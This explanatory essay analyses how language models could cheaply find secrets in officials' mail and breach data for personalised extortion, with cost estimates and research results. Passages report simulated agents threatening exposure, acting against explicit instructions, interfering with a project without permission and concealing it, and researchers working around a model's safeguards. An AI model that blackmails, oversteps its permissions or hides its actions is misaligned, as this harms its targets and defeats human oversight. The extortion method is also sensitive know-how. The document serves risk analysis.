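# AI-Automated Profiling and Personalized Extortion of Officials

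## Blackmail and what AI changes about it

Blackmail means demanding something from a person by threatening to reveal damaging information about them. It is a form of extortion, the offence of obtaining something by threats of any kind, including violence. Officials are attractive targets because they hold powers that other people want to use. "Official" here means anyone with public authority, elected or appointed, from tax inspectors and town planners to senators and judges.

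A threat works through leverage, which is how much worse off the target expects to be after refusing than after complying. Leverage depends only partly on how damaging the secret is. An official who expects the story to come out either way gains nothing by complying, so even a very damaging secret gives the blackmailer no leverage.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, matter to blackmail because they can search somebody's email for damaging secrets. That used to take a person who knew what to look for and had the time to look. A model can also draft the blackmail letter. If the method works on one mailbox, an attacker might run it on ten thousand.

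### What blackmailers want from officials

The simplest demand is for money, and an official who faces it is a victim much like any other. In the 1960s, when exposure could end a career, a ring in the United States blackmailed gay men by using young decoys and posing as vice-squad detectives. According to Slate's *The Chickens and the Bulls* (2012), the victims included a navy admiral, two generals and a congressman. The ring's secret could have ruined the congressman, but the demand that the Manhattan district attorney described was for cash.

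Other groups would rather have information. A study of organised crime in European Union countries, posted by the Global Initiative (2010), found that criminals corrupt police mainly to learn about investigations, operations and competitors, and to protect their continuing business. The European Commission also lists advance knowledge of police operations among the gains from corruption. Both sources describe corruption in general rather than blackmail, but blackmail can also make a detective leak this information.

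Blackmailers can also demand that officials use the powers of their office. New York's State Comptroller chooses the investments of the state's public pension fund, and in 2009 the Comptroller's general counsel recommended against a fund managed by FA Technology Ventures. An anonymous sender then emailed the counsel, threatening to reveal an alleged affair to his wife, government officials and the press unless he recommended the investment. He went to the police, who traced some of the emails to the home computer of a managing partner at the firm. A jury convicted the partner of attempted extortion.

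The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that conviction in *Sekhar v. United States* (2013). The Hobbs Act, the federal statute at issue, defines extortion as obtaining property from another person by wrongful use of force, violence or fear. All nine justices agreed that a lawyer's recommendation is not property that anyone can extort. The majority called the partner's conduct coercion, meaning forcing someone to act. New York law treated coercion as a separate and lesser crime, and Congress had left it out of the Hobbs Act.

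Other statutes have similar gaps. The federal blackmail statute, published on GovInfo, covers only threats to report a violation of federal law, made to obtain money or another valuable thing, and carries at most a year in prison. In England and Wales, section 21 of the Theft Act, *Blackmail*, is broader and covers any "unwarranted demand with menaces". But the blackmailer must intend a gain or a loss, and e-lawresources' *The Law of Blackmail* notes that the Act limits both to money or other property. A demand for a vote or a ruling therefore fits these laws less well than a demand for cash, although it may do the public more harm. Coercion laws like New York's may still cover such a demand.

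### Why secrets suit groups without state power

Much economic work on political influence treated it as a market in bribes and campaign money. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds threats to the model, including smear campaigns and legal harassment as well as violence. Its title, "silver or lead?", is the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. In the earlier model of *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003), all politicians are honest and groups can only threaten them, but the threats can still pull policy away from what the public would prefer. Honesty therefore protects an official much less against threats than against bribes.

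Violence can be very effective against officials, but it tends to drive them out of office. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, as Dal Bó and colleagues recount, two mayors were dead and 222 had stepped down. The FARC wanted those mayors gone, but a smuggler who wants a lorry waved through needs the customs officer to stay in the job, keep the trust of superiors and go on signing forms. Blackmailing the officer over a secret makes that possible, because the blackmailer can carry out the threat by email, without a gunman, and the officer has their own reasons to keep the arrangement quiet.

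Criminal groups also switch methods when the costs and returns of each one change. The American Economic Association describes a study from February 2026 in which higher pay for officials in procurement-sensitive roles reduced wrongdoing, and criminal groups moved from bribery to violence. The study did not cover blackmail, so it cannot show that the same groups would take up a cheaper form of blackmail.

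A case in Milan gives some idea of how such work looks as a business. Prosecutors there have asked for the trial of 74 defendants accused of spying on more than 800 people, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Equalize*, named after the private investigation agency at the centre of the case. Investigators say the group drew on police, tax and social security databases. It allegedly wrote reports on commission and also for blackmail, to influence politics and business. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the group's data covered 800,000 people, including holders of the highest state offices. The Record dates the alleged practice to at least 2019. The alleged methods, database logins and reports written to order, are old ones.

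### Close study or mass attack

The two Milan figures count different things, but we would expect a gap like this because copying a database takes little work, while turning it into a threat that would sway one particular person takes someone a working day.

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, used the difference between scalable and targeted attacks to explain why so few internet users came to harm although so many neglected basic security. A scalable attack, such as a crude threat sent to a million addresses, takes about the same effort however many people it hits. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it is profitable only against people whose value is well above average and visible from outside. Such people are rare, and Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%. Everyone else escapes close attention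 because the expected return doesn't justify the attacker's time.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the same limit into a simple formula for criminals who break into computers:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and building the way in

Because the last term is large, attackers need many victims. They cannot afford to study any of them, since every hour of reading reduces the profit per victim. So they use a generic method that works on almost everybody, such as encrypting all the files and selling the victim the key.

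The 1960s ring shows how much blackmail people could carry out by hand. Time's *The Iniquitous Depths* estimated perhaps 1,000 victims and a total take of up to $2 million, or about $2,000 each. Slate says the ring ran for nearly a decade, which would mean roughly two victims a week, though Slate puts the number of victims in the thousands. The ring reached so many people largely because it didn't study each one. It staged the same compromising scene each time and relied on a single secret that could ruin almost any man who had it.

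Carlini and colleagues claim that with language models, attackers no longer have to choose between studying a few victims closely and targeting many. A model could read each victim's messages, look through their photographs and pick out whatever that person would pay most to hide. In a lecture later the same year, *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) went further, saying that there is very likely something that could be used to blackmail every person, but he gave no data for this. The earlier paper includes experiments, and in one of them a model found an affair in old corporate email. However, the experiments start with the attacker already inside the victim's computer and end before anyone receives a threat.

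One of the paper's arguments also applies poorly to officials. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals can tolerate language models' mistakes, because if 10% of attempts fail, the criminal loses 10% of the value. That holds for break-ins that fail unnoticed, but the recipient of a failed blackmail letter knows that a crime is under way and may call the police, as the general counsel in New York did.

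The old limit, the cost of an investigator's labour, never protected all officials equally. Cabinet ministers were always worth a month of investigation because their value is high and visible. The limit mainly protected lower-level officials, such as county procurement officers and junior regulators, whose signatures have some value but not enough to justify that expense. The European study from the Global Initiative identifies local political and administrative authorities as the most likely targets of organised crime. If language models remove the limit, these officials have the most protection to lose. It still needs to be tested whether the models do so for people who hold public office and can call on the police.

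### Three attackers

Cheap reading helps only an attacker who was short of readers, so it matters who the attacker is.

Criminals who use AI as a tool mostly want money, and sometimes a warning about a police raid or a contract steered in their favor. Carlini and colleagues consider an attacker of this kind, a capable group that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and is short of money and staff time. AI can do the work the group lacks staff time for, but it does not get the group into a well-guarded government account or protect it from arrest.

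A state intelligence service would want information and influence, probably over years, more than cash. Carlini and colleagues left states out of their analysis because, they argued, states already have all the resources they need and the models of early 2025 would add little. Carlini's lecture, however, gives a reason to think AI could help states. Tracking one person around a city used to take at least a few people, so lack of staff limited surveillance to a small number of targets at once. The two views are compatible because a service could always study any official it chose, but never all of them. A service also has more to lose from clumsiness, since one reported threat can alert a whole ministry.

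The remaining attacker is the AI system itself. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Carlini distinguishes this from misuse, in which a person who wants to do harm uses the model's skill, and puts "want" in quotation marks when applying it to a model. A chess program does not want anything either, but it reliably makes moves that lead to winning. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar distinction, listing blackmail and extortion under malicious use and treating systems that operate outside their intended limits as malfunctions.

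Such a system would need to be able to act to blackmail anyone. A chatbot that only answers questions can hardly do this, but an AI agent can, because it is a model that uses tools such as email, files and the web to carry out tasks over many steps. To be useful, an agent needs delegated access, which is permission from a user or employer to read and act on their accounts. An office that lets an agent sort a minister's mail and book the minister's travel has given it reading access that a criminal would have to steal.

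A misaligned AI's demands would depend on its aim. An official who can order a shutdown, grant a licence or allocate computing power could help with many aims, so the AI seems more likely to demand a favourable decision than cash. Cash could still be useful, since computing power costs money. In tests in 2025, models in simulated workplaces threatened to expose people's secrets. Outside a simulation, an AI system has no legal identity or bank account of its own, and it can ordinarily run only on machines that other people can inspect and switch off.

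### Five steps

All three attackers have to get through the same sequence.

| Step | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The attacker gets to read the official's mail, messages or leaked records | The accounts stay closed, or the leaked records are thin |
| Search | The attacker finds a secret and judges correctly that the official would want it hidden | There is nothing damaging, or the find is false |
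| Threat | A believable demand reaches the official | The AI model refuses to write it, a filter or an aide intercepts it, or it reads like a bluff |
| Response | The official complies and stays silent | The official refuses, stalls or reports it |
| Exposure | The attacker is able to publish, and people would believe the story and care | No outlet takes it, or the public shrugs |

Exposure is the last stage of blackmail, and a successful blackmailer never reaches it. The threat must still be credible, because the official weighs it when deciding how to respond. Publishing the secret also removes the attacker's leverage, so an attacker who publishes it has usually failed already.

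Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeds four times in five, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three. If one step instead succeeds only one time in twenty, the chain succeeds about 2% of the time, and no more than 5% even if the other four steps never fail. The blackmail attempt in New York got through access and search with little more than a rumour about an affair, which had reached one of the firm's partners. The threat arrived and the official understood it, but the attempt failed at the response step, where a better tool for reading email would not have helped.

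## How an AI system could reach officials' private records

The sender of the New York emails relied on a rumour, but an attacker who wants to threaten thousands of officials needs written records. Someone else may have already stolen those records, or the attacker can break into the officials' accounts. An AI system may also already have access to the accounts because the office gave it access to help with work.

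### Records that someone has already stolen

Breach data are private records that someone took from a hacked or careless organisation and then sold or published. They are the easiest material for a blackmailer to use, because the records have already been taken and reading them alerts nobody.

A 2015 hack of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) exposed the records of 21.5 million people, according to OPM (2015). Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners, according to a breakdown reproduced by the Homeland Security Digital Library (HSDL). The data covered health, criminal and financial history, as well as family and other personal relationships, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015). Some files also contained findings from investigators'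 interviews.

Governments run these investigations partly to find out whether someone could be pressured, so each file is close to a ready-made profile of that person's relationships, habits, finances and vulnerabilities. But the files are now more than eleven years old, and many of the people in them have since paid off debts, ended marriages or left government.

In December 2015, OPM said it would monitor for misuse of the data. No blackmail using the files has come to light, but this is weak reassurance because an intelligence service that used them well would leave no public trace. No sale of the files has come to light either, so ordinary criminals have probably never had them.

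A theft of FBI staff data in September 2026 led to a threat against the Bureau itself. The thieves, ShinyHunters, normally make their money from data extortion (stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish it). *ShinyHunters trades financial extortion for a reckless war of ego* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they broke into the FBI's recruitment website and claimed to have data on almost every agent. Samples contained agents' contact details, duty assignments and information about their relatives. The stolen files reportedly also included medical and psychological records, according to *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026). *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some of the exposed analysts worked on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. The FBI had not confirmed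 the type or amount of data when Kapko wrote.

ShinyHunters wanted the FBI to withdraw or amend a public notice from May about the group's methods, and did not ask for money this time. Among other things, the group disputed that it had ever claimed to hold embarrassing photos or videos in order to extort victims. Like the New York emails, the threat was meant to obtain an official act. On 28 September the group said it would not publish the files (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*). It also said it had never intended to (Arghire, 2026, *ShinyHunters Defiant After FBI Calls on Members to Come Forward*). By 3 October Jordanian authorities had detained the hacker who allegedly controlled the group, and he was cooperating with the FBI, Reuters reported.

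The group's promise gives the agents only a little protection. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official quoted by Kapko, pointed out that samples had already spread too widely to be recovered. She added that thieves who send a victim a sample have probably made at least five copies of all the data.

In October 2026 the leak site DDoSecrets published internal records on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the Department of Homeland Security. Hacktivists had obtained the records, according to *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026). Publication makes such records easy to get but removes much of their leverage. Some leverage remains because a damaging detail buried in so many records does little harm until somebody finds it and shows it to someone the official wants to keep it from.

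Personnel files are also weak blackmail material because much of their content is information that people gave their employer themselves. An official who admitted a gambling debt in a security interview has little reason to fear a threat to tell the agency, though a threat to tell family or the press might still work.

### Breaking in

People's messages are more likely to contain what they hide from their employers. An intruder who gains access can read them up to the present day, and state-linked groups have done this repeatedly. In July 2026, cyber agencies warned about Laundry Bear, a Russia-linked group that steals government email by sending messages that can work even if the recipient only views or previews them. *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the group had compromised more than ten Western organisations.

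Officials' private conversations are also vulnerable on encrypted apps. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, told Politico in June 2026 that operatives linked to the Russian government had compromised his Signal account four to five months earlier, according to Raw Story's *GOP lawmaker's encrypted messaging account hacked by Russia* (2026). Signal's encryption protects messages in transit between phones, but someone who takes over an account at one end can still read them. Both operations were probably espionage, and no blackmail has come to light in either case.

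Someone can read stolen records without having broken in to get them. The FBI said in October 2026 that China-linked hackers, who had stolen email in Southeast Asia, ran a portal that gave third parties access to stolen mail, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026). If such access became widely available, a criminal with no hacking skill could use a language model to search the stolen mail. AI can also do some of the breaking in, as it did in a 2025 extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

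An intruder can also hijack an AI tool that the victim already uses. This happened in October 2026 at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which published its own account of the theft. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the preparations began in June, when an engineer clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. The engineer had been trying to install an AI coding tool, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the team that manages the wallets, which hold and send the exchange's coins.

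In September someone posing as a project director approached another engineer through a genuine job site. After two interviews for a job that didn't exist, the engineer downloaded a test assignment onto a work computer. Hidden code in the assignment let the attackers in. On 20 October, through that computer, they accessed one of Binance's internal AI tools and used it to compromise the machines of two more engineers. One of those machines held a credential for deploying software on Binance's systems. Nine days later the attackers used the credential to take about $6.3 billion (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B*). They emptied five of the wallets within four minutes.

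Ori Segal, a security executive, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the Binance hack was that the victim had AI, and that none of the other steps needed a model. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool could do more than it should have.

The attackers wanted coins, and the attack did not involve anyone's secrets. However, an intruder who hijacked a ministry's AI assistant would get access to whatever it could read for its users, so one break-in could expose records that would otherwise take many break-ins to reach. If staff use the assistant to ask questions about their email, the intruder can search that email too, and those searches may look like ordinary office use.

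Such a break-in would still take a lot of work. The Binance attack took about five months, and much of it consisted of people deceiving other people. Binance says it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Attackers who have to work this hard will probably choose a central bank or a cabinet office over a county procurement department, unless hijacking one tool gives them access to thousands of accounts.

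Segal also said that such break-ins may go unreported because an engineer who begins to suspect that an interview is fake can't report it without telling their employer about the job hunt. Segal had no information that this had happened at Binance. An official who let an intruder in through a dating site would have a similar reason to keep quiet, and the intruder would also have learned a secret about them.

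### Access that the office grants

How much an AI system can read through delegated access depends on what the office has connected to it. If a staff member pastes a draft speech into a chatbot, the chatbot receives only that speech. An assistant connected to the office mail system can usually read everything its user can, including years of old correspondence, the calendar and shared files. It can also read new messages as they arrive.

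Some governments already use AI on a large scale. GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov. The risk of blackmail depends on how many offices have an AI assistant that can open mail by itself. The user count doesn't measure how many people have given a model access to their mailboxes, and the extent of such access in parliaments and civilian ministries is even less clear.

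An assistant of that kind can come across a secret without looking for one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, built a simulation in which a founder was closing down a startup and asked an AI agent on his laptop to send investors their final notice. During this and later tasks, the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read board minutes, letters from lawyers and a list of assets that included a $35,000 transfer to the founder. In another run, the agent sent its findings to the company's lawyer over a chat system and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. It was exposing a fraud and demanded nothing for itself, but the same permissions to read files and send messages would be enough for blackmail.

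Many officials know that a journalist or a court may one day ask for their work email, so they use a private phone for personal business and romantic affairs. An assistant that can read only the work account may therefore find plenty of indiscreet remarks about colleagues but nothing that would end a career.

### One model in thousands of inboxes

Human assistants have long read officials' mail, and some have betrayed the officials they worked for. AI differs because thousands of offices may use copies of the same model.

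Suppose 5,000 offices each have an assistant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing a secret in a given year. We should expect about five cases that year, whether the assistants are people or software. If they are people who decide independently, there will almost never be more than 15. But copies of one model share the same flaws, so a bad update that raised the chance to one in two would lead to about 2,500 cases. Corrupting half of 5,000 human aides in the same week would be very hard, and some of them would report the attempt.

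Lynch and colleagues provide some evidence that copies of a model behave alike. They gave different models the same role, an agent working on a research project it had objected to, and ran the simulation 20 times for each model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project without permission in 19 runs, and xAI's Grok 4.3 did so in 3. The choice of model therefore largely determined how often the agent interfered, but copies of the same model still varied, with Gemini hiding its interference in 11 runs and disclosing it in the other 8. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, so the rates don't carry over to a minister's office.

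Shared flaws also help defenders. A government that discovers one corrupt aide learns very little about the others, but investigators who find the flaw in one copy of a model know to check the other copies, and the supplier can withdraw the model from every office at once.

A model that handles all 5,000 inboxes normally cannot combine what it reads in them. The model is a large file of numbers, and answering questions doesn't change that file. For each session, the surrounding software gives the model text such as the user's request and the relevant emails, and the model keeps none of it when the session ends. Products that seem to remember their users store notes and give them to the model in later sessions, usually only for the same user. The mail system also checks permissions, so a copy of the model that works for one minister cannot open another minister's mailbox.

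Missing memory is the weaker of these barriers. In the research-project simulation, Gemini started a new session with only a short log of earlier events. It worked out what it had supposedly objected to in the preceding weeks by reading the team's direct messages and channel history. The researchers had invented that history, but a real agent could recover its past the same way wherever it can access the records. Copies in different offices could also share information through a common folder or by email.

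Permissions are a firmer barrier, as long as they are narrow. They fail if an administrator gives one agent access to a whole ministry's mail because that is easier than setting up separate accounts. Even with perfect separation, each copy of the AI could still blackmail the official whose mail it reads, since one inbox may be enough. Separation mostly prevents the AI from using one official's mail to find or confirm another's secret, and from coordinating a campaign. The protection is incomplete because each inbox also contains what other people wrote to its owner. For example, the copy that reads a chief of staff's mail may learn more about the minister than the copy that reads the minister's own mail.

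### What each attacker would choose

A criminal who wants to threaten many officials would start with breach data, which an AI system can read on the criminal's own computer, where no employer is watching. Breached personnel files cover junior staff as thoroughly as their bosses, so they expose lower-level officials who used to be safer because investigating them cost too much. But these files may be old, incomplete and also held by rival criminals. Messages are more useful, but the criminal must break in to get them or buy them from someone who has. An official's AI assistant is useful to a criminal only if it has been hijacked.

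A misaligned AI would instead prefer to use access it already has. If an office has given it access to current mail, it can read that mail without doing anything suspicious, because reading mail is its job. Breaking into another system would mean running hacking tools on a machine that the AI's operator can inspect, and could get the AI shut down before it found anything. Downloading a published leak would be less risky than hacking, but an agent with web access would still need an innocent explanation for the download.

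A criminal can pick an official first and then look for records, but the AI can only read the mail of officials who use it. The official with the power to grant its demand may work in an office that bought a different product.

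## Finding secrets in private records, and what it costs

An attacker who can open an official's mailbox still has to find the secrets in it. Most messages are about routine matters such as meetings, and the sensitive ones are rarely labeled. Older software can search for particular words and numbers, but a language model can also try to infer what the messages reveal together and whether the official would want that kept private.

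### The Enron emails

Researchers who want to test this need a large collection of real private email, and few people volunteer theirs. They usually use emails from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) reports that an investigation into the company led to the release of about 1.5 million emails. The version used today is smaller, partly because its maintainers removed documents at employees' request.

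Carlini and colleagues worked with half a million of these emails, sent or received by 150 employees. They first looked for passwords, credit card numbers and social security numbers, which have a recognisable form. For comparison, they ran Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a scanning tool companies use to stop confidential data from leaking. The scanner found slightly more than 300 passwords with a precision (the share of flagged items that were actually passwords) just below 70%. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%.

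The AI models searched better than the scanner but cost much more. The scanner searched the whole archive for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that using a model was worth the extra money if a stolen password would sell for more than about 40 cents.

Evidence of an affair has no fixed format, so a scanner cannot search for it. To test whether a model could find it, the researchers sorted the emails into 150 overlapping sets, one for each employee. They gave each set to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe the people that employee was emailing. In one man's mail, the model picked out two women. It inferred that one was his wife, because she and the man wrote to each other affectionately and discussed groceries and errands. The other was a coworker. He flirted with her, met her in secret,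 and arranged breakfasts and rides to work with her. The model's output said that he was having an affair, and the researchers report that this was correct.

The model had not been searching for an affair in particular, and the clues were scattered across many emails that would mean little on their own. Finding and connecting such clues used to require a human investigator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model tested that could do it reliably.

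Still, this is only one success, and the paper gives no count of the secrets the model missed in the other mailboxes or of any innocent friendships it mistook for affairs. The Enron emails had also been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have seen them, or articles about them, during training, an advantage it would not have with a minister's private mail. On the other hand, employees probably had some of the most sensitive messages removed from the archive, whereas a freshly stolen mailbox would be unfiltered.

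The models in the paper date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now several generations old. There is no known repeat of the affair test with a 2026 model. The 2026 test collection, meant to help build search engines that handle sensitive documents properly, uses 1,702 Enron emails that annotators had sorted into categories, including "purely personal". Those labels could help score a repeat of the test, but they don't record which personal emails would have damaged anyone.

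### Photographs, phone calls and scanned pages

Models can also find secrets outside email. One of the paper's authors had an open model, based on Llama 3.2 Vision, describe 540 photographs he took with his phone in 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then summarised the descriptions. The models recovered his relatives' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions, mostly from pictures of documents, and reconstructed his travels. They also found medical information on a photographed invoice. The test covered only one person, but many people photograph their paperwork and forget about it.

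Carlini and colleagues used an experimental Gemini model to search 680 Enron call recordings, about 23 hours in total, for at most $15. The model found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, a handful of remarks about illegal acts, and some secret codes and card numbers. In one call, staff appeared to be inventing a reason to shut down a power plant. A person could listen to all the recordings in three working days, so the saving on this archive is modest, but it would be far larger for an attacker with recordings from a thousand phones.

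The researchers also tested scanned documents, using 83,741 pages that the US government released in March 2025 about the assassination of President Kennedy. A model flagged 767 different numbers as social security numbers, and 708 of them (92.3%) were genuine. Some were handwritten on poor scans. The older method, which converts each page to text and then searches it, found only 142. The model searched for personal data only after the researchers worked around its safeguards, and even then it refused to process 1,067 images.

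Most of the world's officials don't write in English. To test other languages, Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 Enron documents, half of which contained passwords. The scanning tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total. The language model's count varied by no more than 6% between languages. A criminal group therefore no longer needs a Bengali speaker to search a mailbox in Dhaka, though it may still need one to judge what would cause a scandal there.

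Researchers can't use old archives to measure how much a model misses, because nobody has a full list of what the archives contain. They can instead write the test material themselves. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested 25 models on 300 invented snippets of text, 200 of which contained something sensitive. With personal details such as names and phone numbers, the models' main fault was flagging too much rather than missing things.

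### What people reveal without writing it down

Some facts about a person can be inferred from their records even when the records don't contain them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which a system of four AI agents inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

An attacker may not need access to the records. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outsider could learn by corresponding with someone's AI assistant. The researchers invented ten people and gave each an assistant with a memory of that person's daily life. They then added records that pointed to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking. A second model saw only the message and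 the reply, and tried to guess the sensitive fact. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers repeated the test without the added records and subtracted that score.

The researchers ran the test with and without an instruction to protect the user's privacy. With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the sensitive fact. But in 25.2% of cases, at least one of five replies revealed enough for the second model to include the fact among its three guesses. The figure was about 16% for both Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The clues came from details meant to help the user, such as a request for a fridge to keep medicine cold, which can suggest diabetes. Without the instruction, Muse Spark 1.3 named the fact outright in 55% of cases.

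For blackmail, these inferences are mostly useful for deciding where to look. An attacker who guesses that an official has money trouble knows which bank emails to read, but the guess is not evidence he could show a newspaper. Research on these inferences is also limited. Only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models deals with indirect inference, according to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). *Beyond PII* (2025) points to a lack of real-world datasets, which is why so many results concern invented people.

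People also write things under a false name that they would never put in an email. Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could identify such writers. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person based on their posts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. It therefore identified 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

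A blackmailer would more likely start with a known official and look for a hidden account. The researchers also tested this direction, matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system summarized each person, shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, had one model choose among them and had a stronger model check the choice. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. A statistical method that once identified people from their film ratings found 0.1%. Matching by similarity alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having models reason about the candidates.

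People who have written more are much easier to match across forums. In a test on Reddit, the researchers tried to match users' posts in one film forum with their posts in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These results probably overstate the danger to a careful official. People who linked a forum account to their LinkedIn page weren't hiding, and may have left more clues than someone who was. But officials' speeches, interviews and biographies give a model plenty of text to compare with an anonymous account.

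### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues put the cost of reading the whole Enron archive with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at several thousand dollars. If the total was $3,000, each of the 150 mailboxes cost $20 to read, and 10,000 mailboxes would cost $200,000. If prices fell tenfold, reading those 10,000 mailboxes would cost $20,000.

Prices have probably fallen further already. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, so $3,000 pays for reading about a billion tokens. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious software packages, lists what its researchers paid per million input tokens for three cheap models: $0.05 for GPT-5 nano, $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna. At those prices, a billion tokens cost $50 to $200, or 33 cents to $1.33 a mailbox. Reading 10,000 mailboxes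 would cost roughly $3,300 to $13,300, plus a little for the model's answers.

That estimate assumes that one of these cheap models would have noticed the affair. Nobody has shown this, but there is some reason to expect it. GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was at launch, and was better at finding passwords. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had dropped remarkably fast. Earlier estimates it cites put the yearly drop at a factor of about 3 on one mathematics test and 24 on another. But Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on hard tests came from models that cost more to run. An attacker who insists on the best model available will save less.

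Mailboxes have grown as well. The Enron employees averaged about 3,300 emails each. Searching the mailbox of an official who has kept 50,000 would cost 15 times as much, which brings the price back to between $5 and $20 even with a cheap model. An attacker could save money by having a cheap model discard the dull messages before a better one reads the rest, but dull messages can matter. In the Enron case, emails about groceries helped show which of the two women was the wife.

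Criminals say they already run such searches on stolen company files. A group called TITAN claims that its AI tool sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, finds those that would most damage a company's reputation, looks for signs of tax evasion and calculates the largest ransom the victim could pay. *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists") (Samusenko, 2026) relays a claim from the security company Positive Technologies that the tool handles up to 700 gigabytes in less than an hour. Leaked chats show members of another group, The Gentlemen, discussing the same idea. LeMagIT's *Ransomware & IA* (2026) also reports that extortionists now use AI to assess what stolen data are worth.

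TITAN has an interest in frightening its victims, and its figure is hard to believe if it means that a model reads everything. As plain text, 700 gigabytes would be about 175 billion tokens. Reading them would cost almost $9,000 at GPT-5 nano's price, and doing it within an hour on the group's own machines would require a sizeable data centre. The tool more likely skips videos and backups, sorts most files by name and type, and reads a small share of them. That may be enough to find a company's contracts and tax papers, but it would be much less likely to find an affair that shows only in the tone of a few hundred emails.

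### Embarrassing secrets and serious ones

Searching for secrets is profitable only if enough people have them. Carlini claims that everyone could be blackmailed over something, because people have many kinds of secrets. One person may be having an affair, another may have lied on a CV, and a third may have cheated in a school exam.

The experiments only partly support the claim. A year of one researcher's photographs contained private medical information, and most people's phones probably hold something similar. But the Enron test produced only one reported affair from 150 mailboxes. That is far from everyone, though it is a minimum, since the model may have missed some affairs and people may have kept others out of their work email.

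Carlini's claim also combines three conditions. The person must have something to hide, the attacker must have access to a record of it, and the threat of exposure must be strong enough to change what the person does. The first is plausibly true of nearly everyone, but the other two are much harder to meet. If, for illustration, 90% of officials have something embarrassing in their past, the attacker's records show it for half of those, and it is serious enough to make one in ten of that half comply, then the attacker has a usable secret for 4.5% of officials.

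The seriousness of a secret depends on how much leverage it gives, which is hard to judge from how private it is. Most people would rather not discuss their blood pressure or religion with strangers, and Huang and colleagues reasonably count both as sensitive, but hardly any official would break the law to keep either quiet. A minister who cheated in an exam at sixteen might face an awkward headline, while a planning officer who accepted a holiday from a developer could be dismissed or prosecuted.

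Whether a private fact is compromising often depends on the official's job. A judge's dinner with an old friend is harmless unless the friend has a case before the court, and an unpaid tax bill would hurt a tax inspector far more than a museum director. A model that reads only the mailbox may miss such connections. It may also flag a scandal where there is none if the emails don't show that a couple has separated or that newspapers covered the story years ago.

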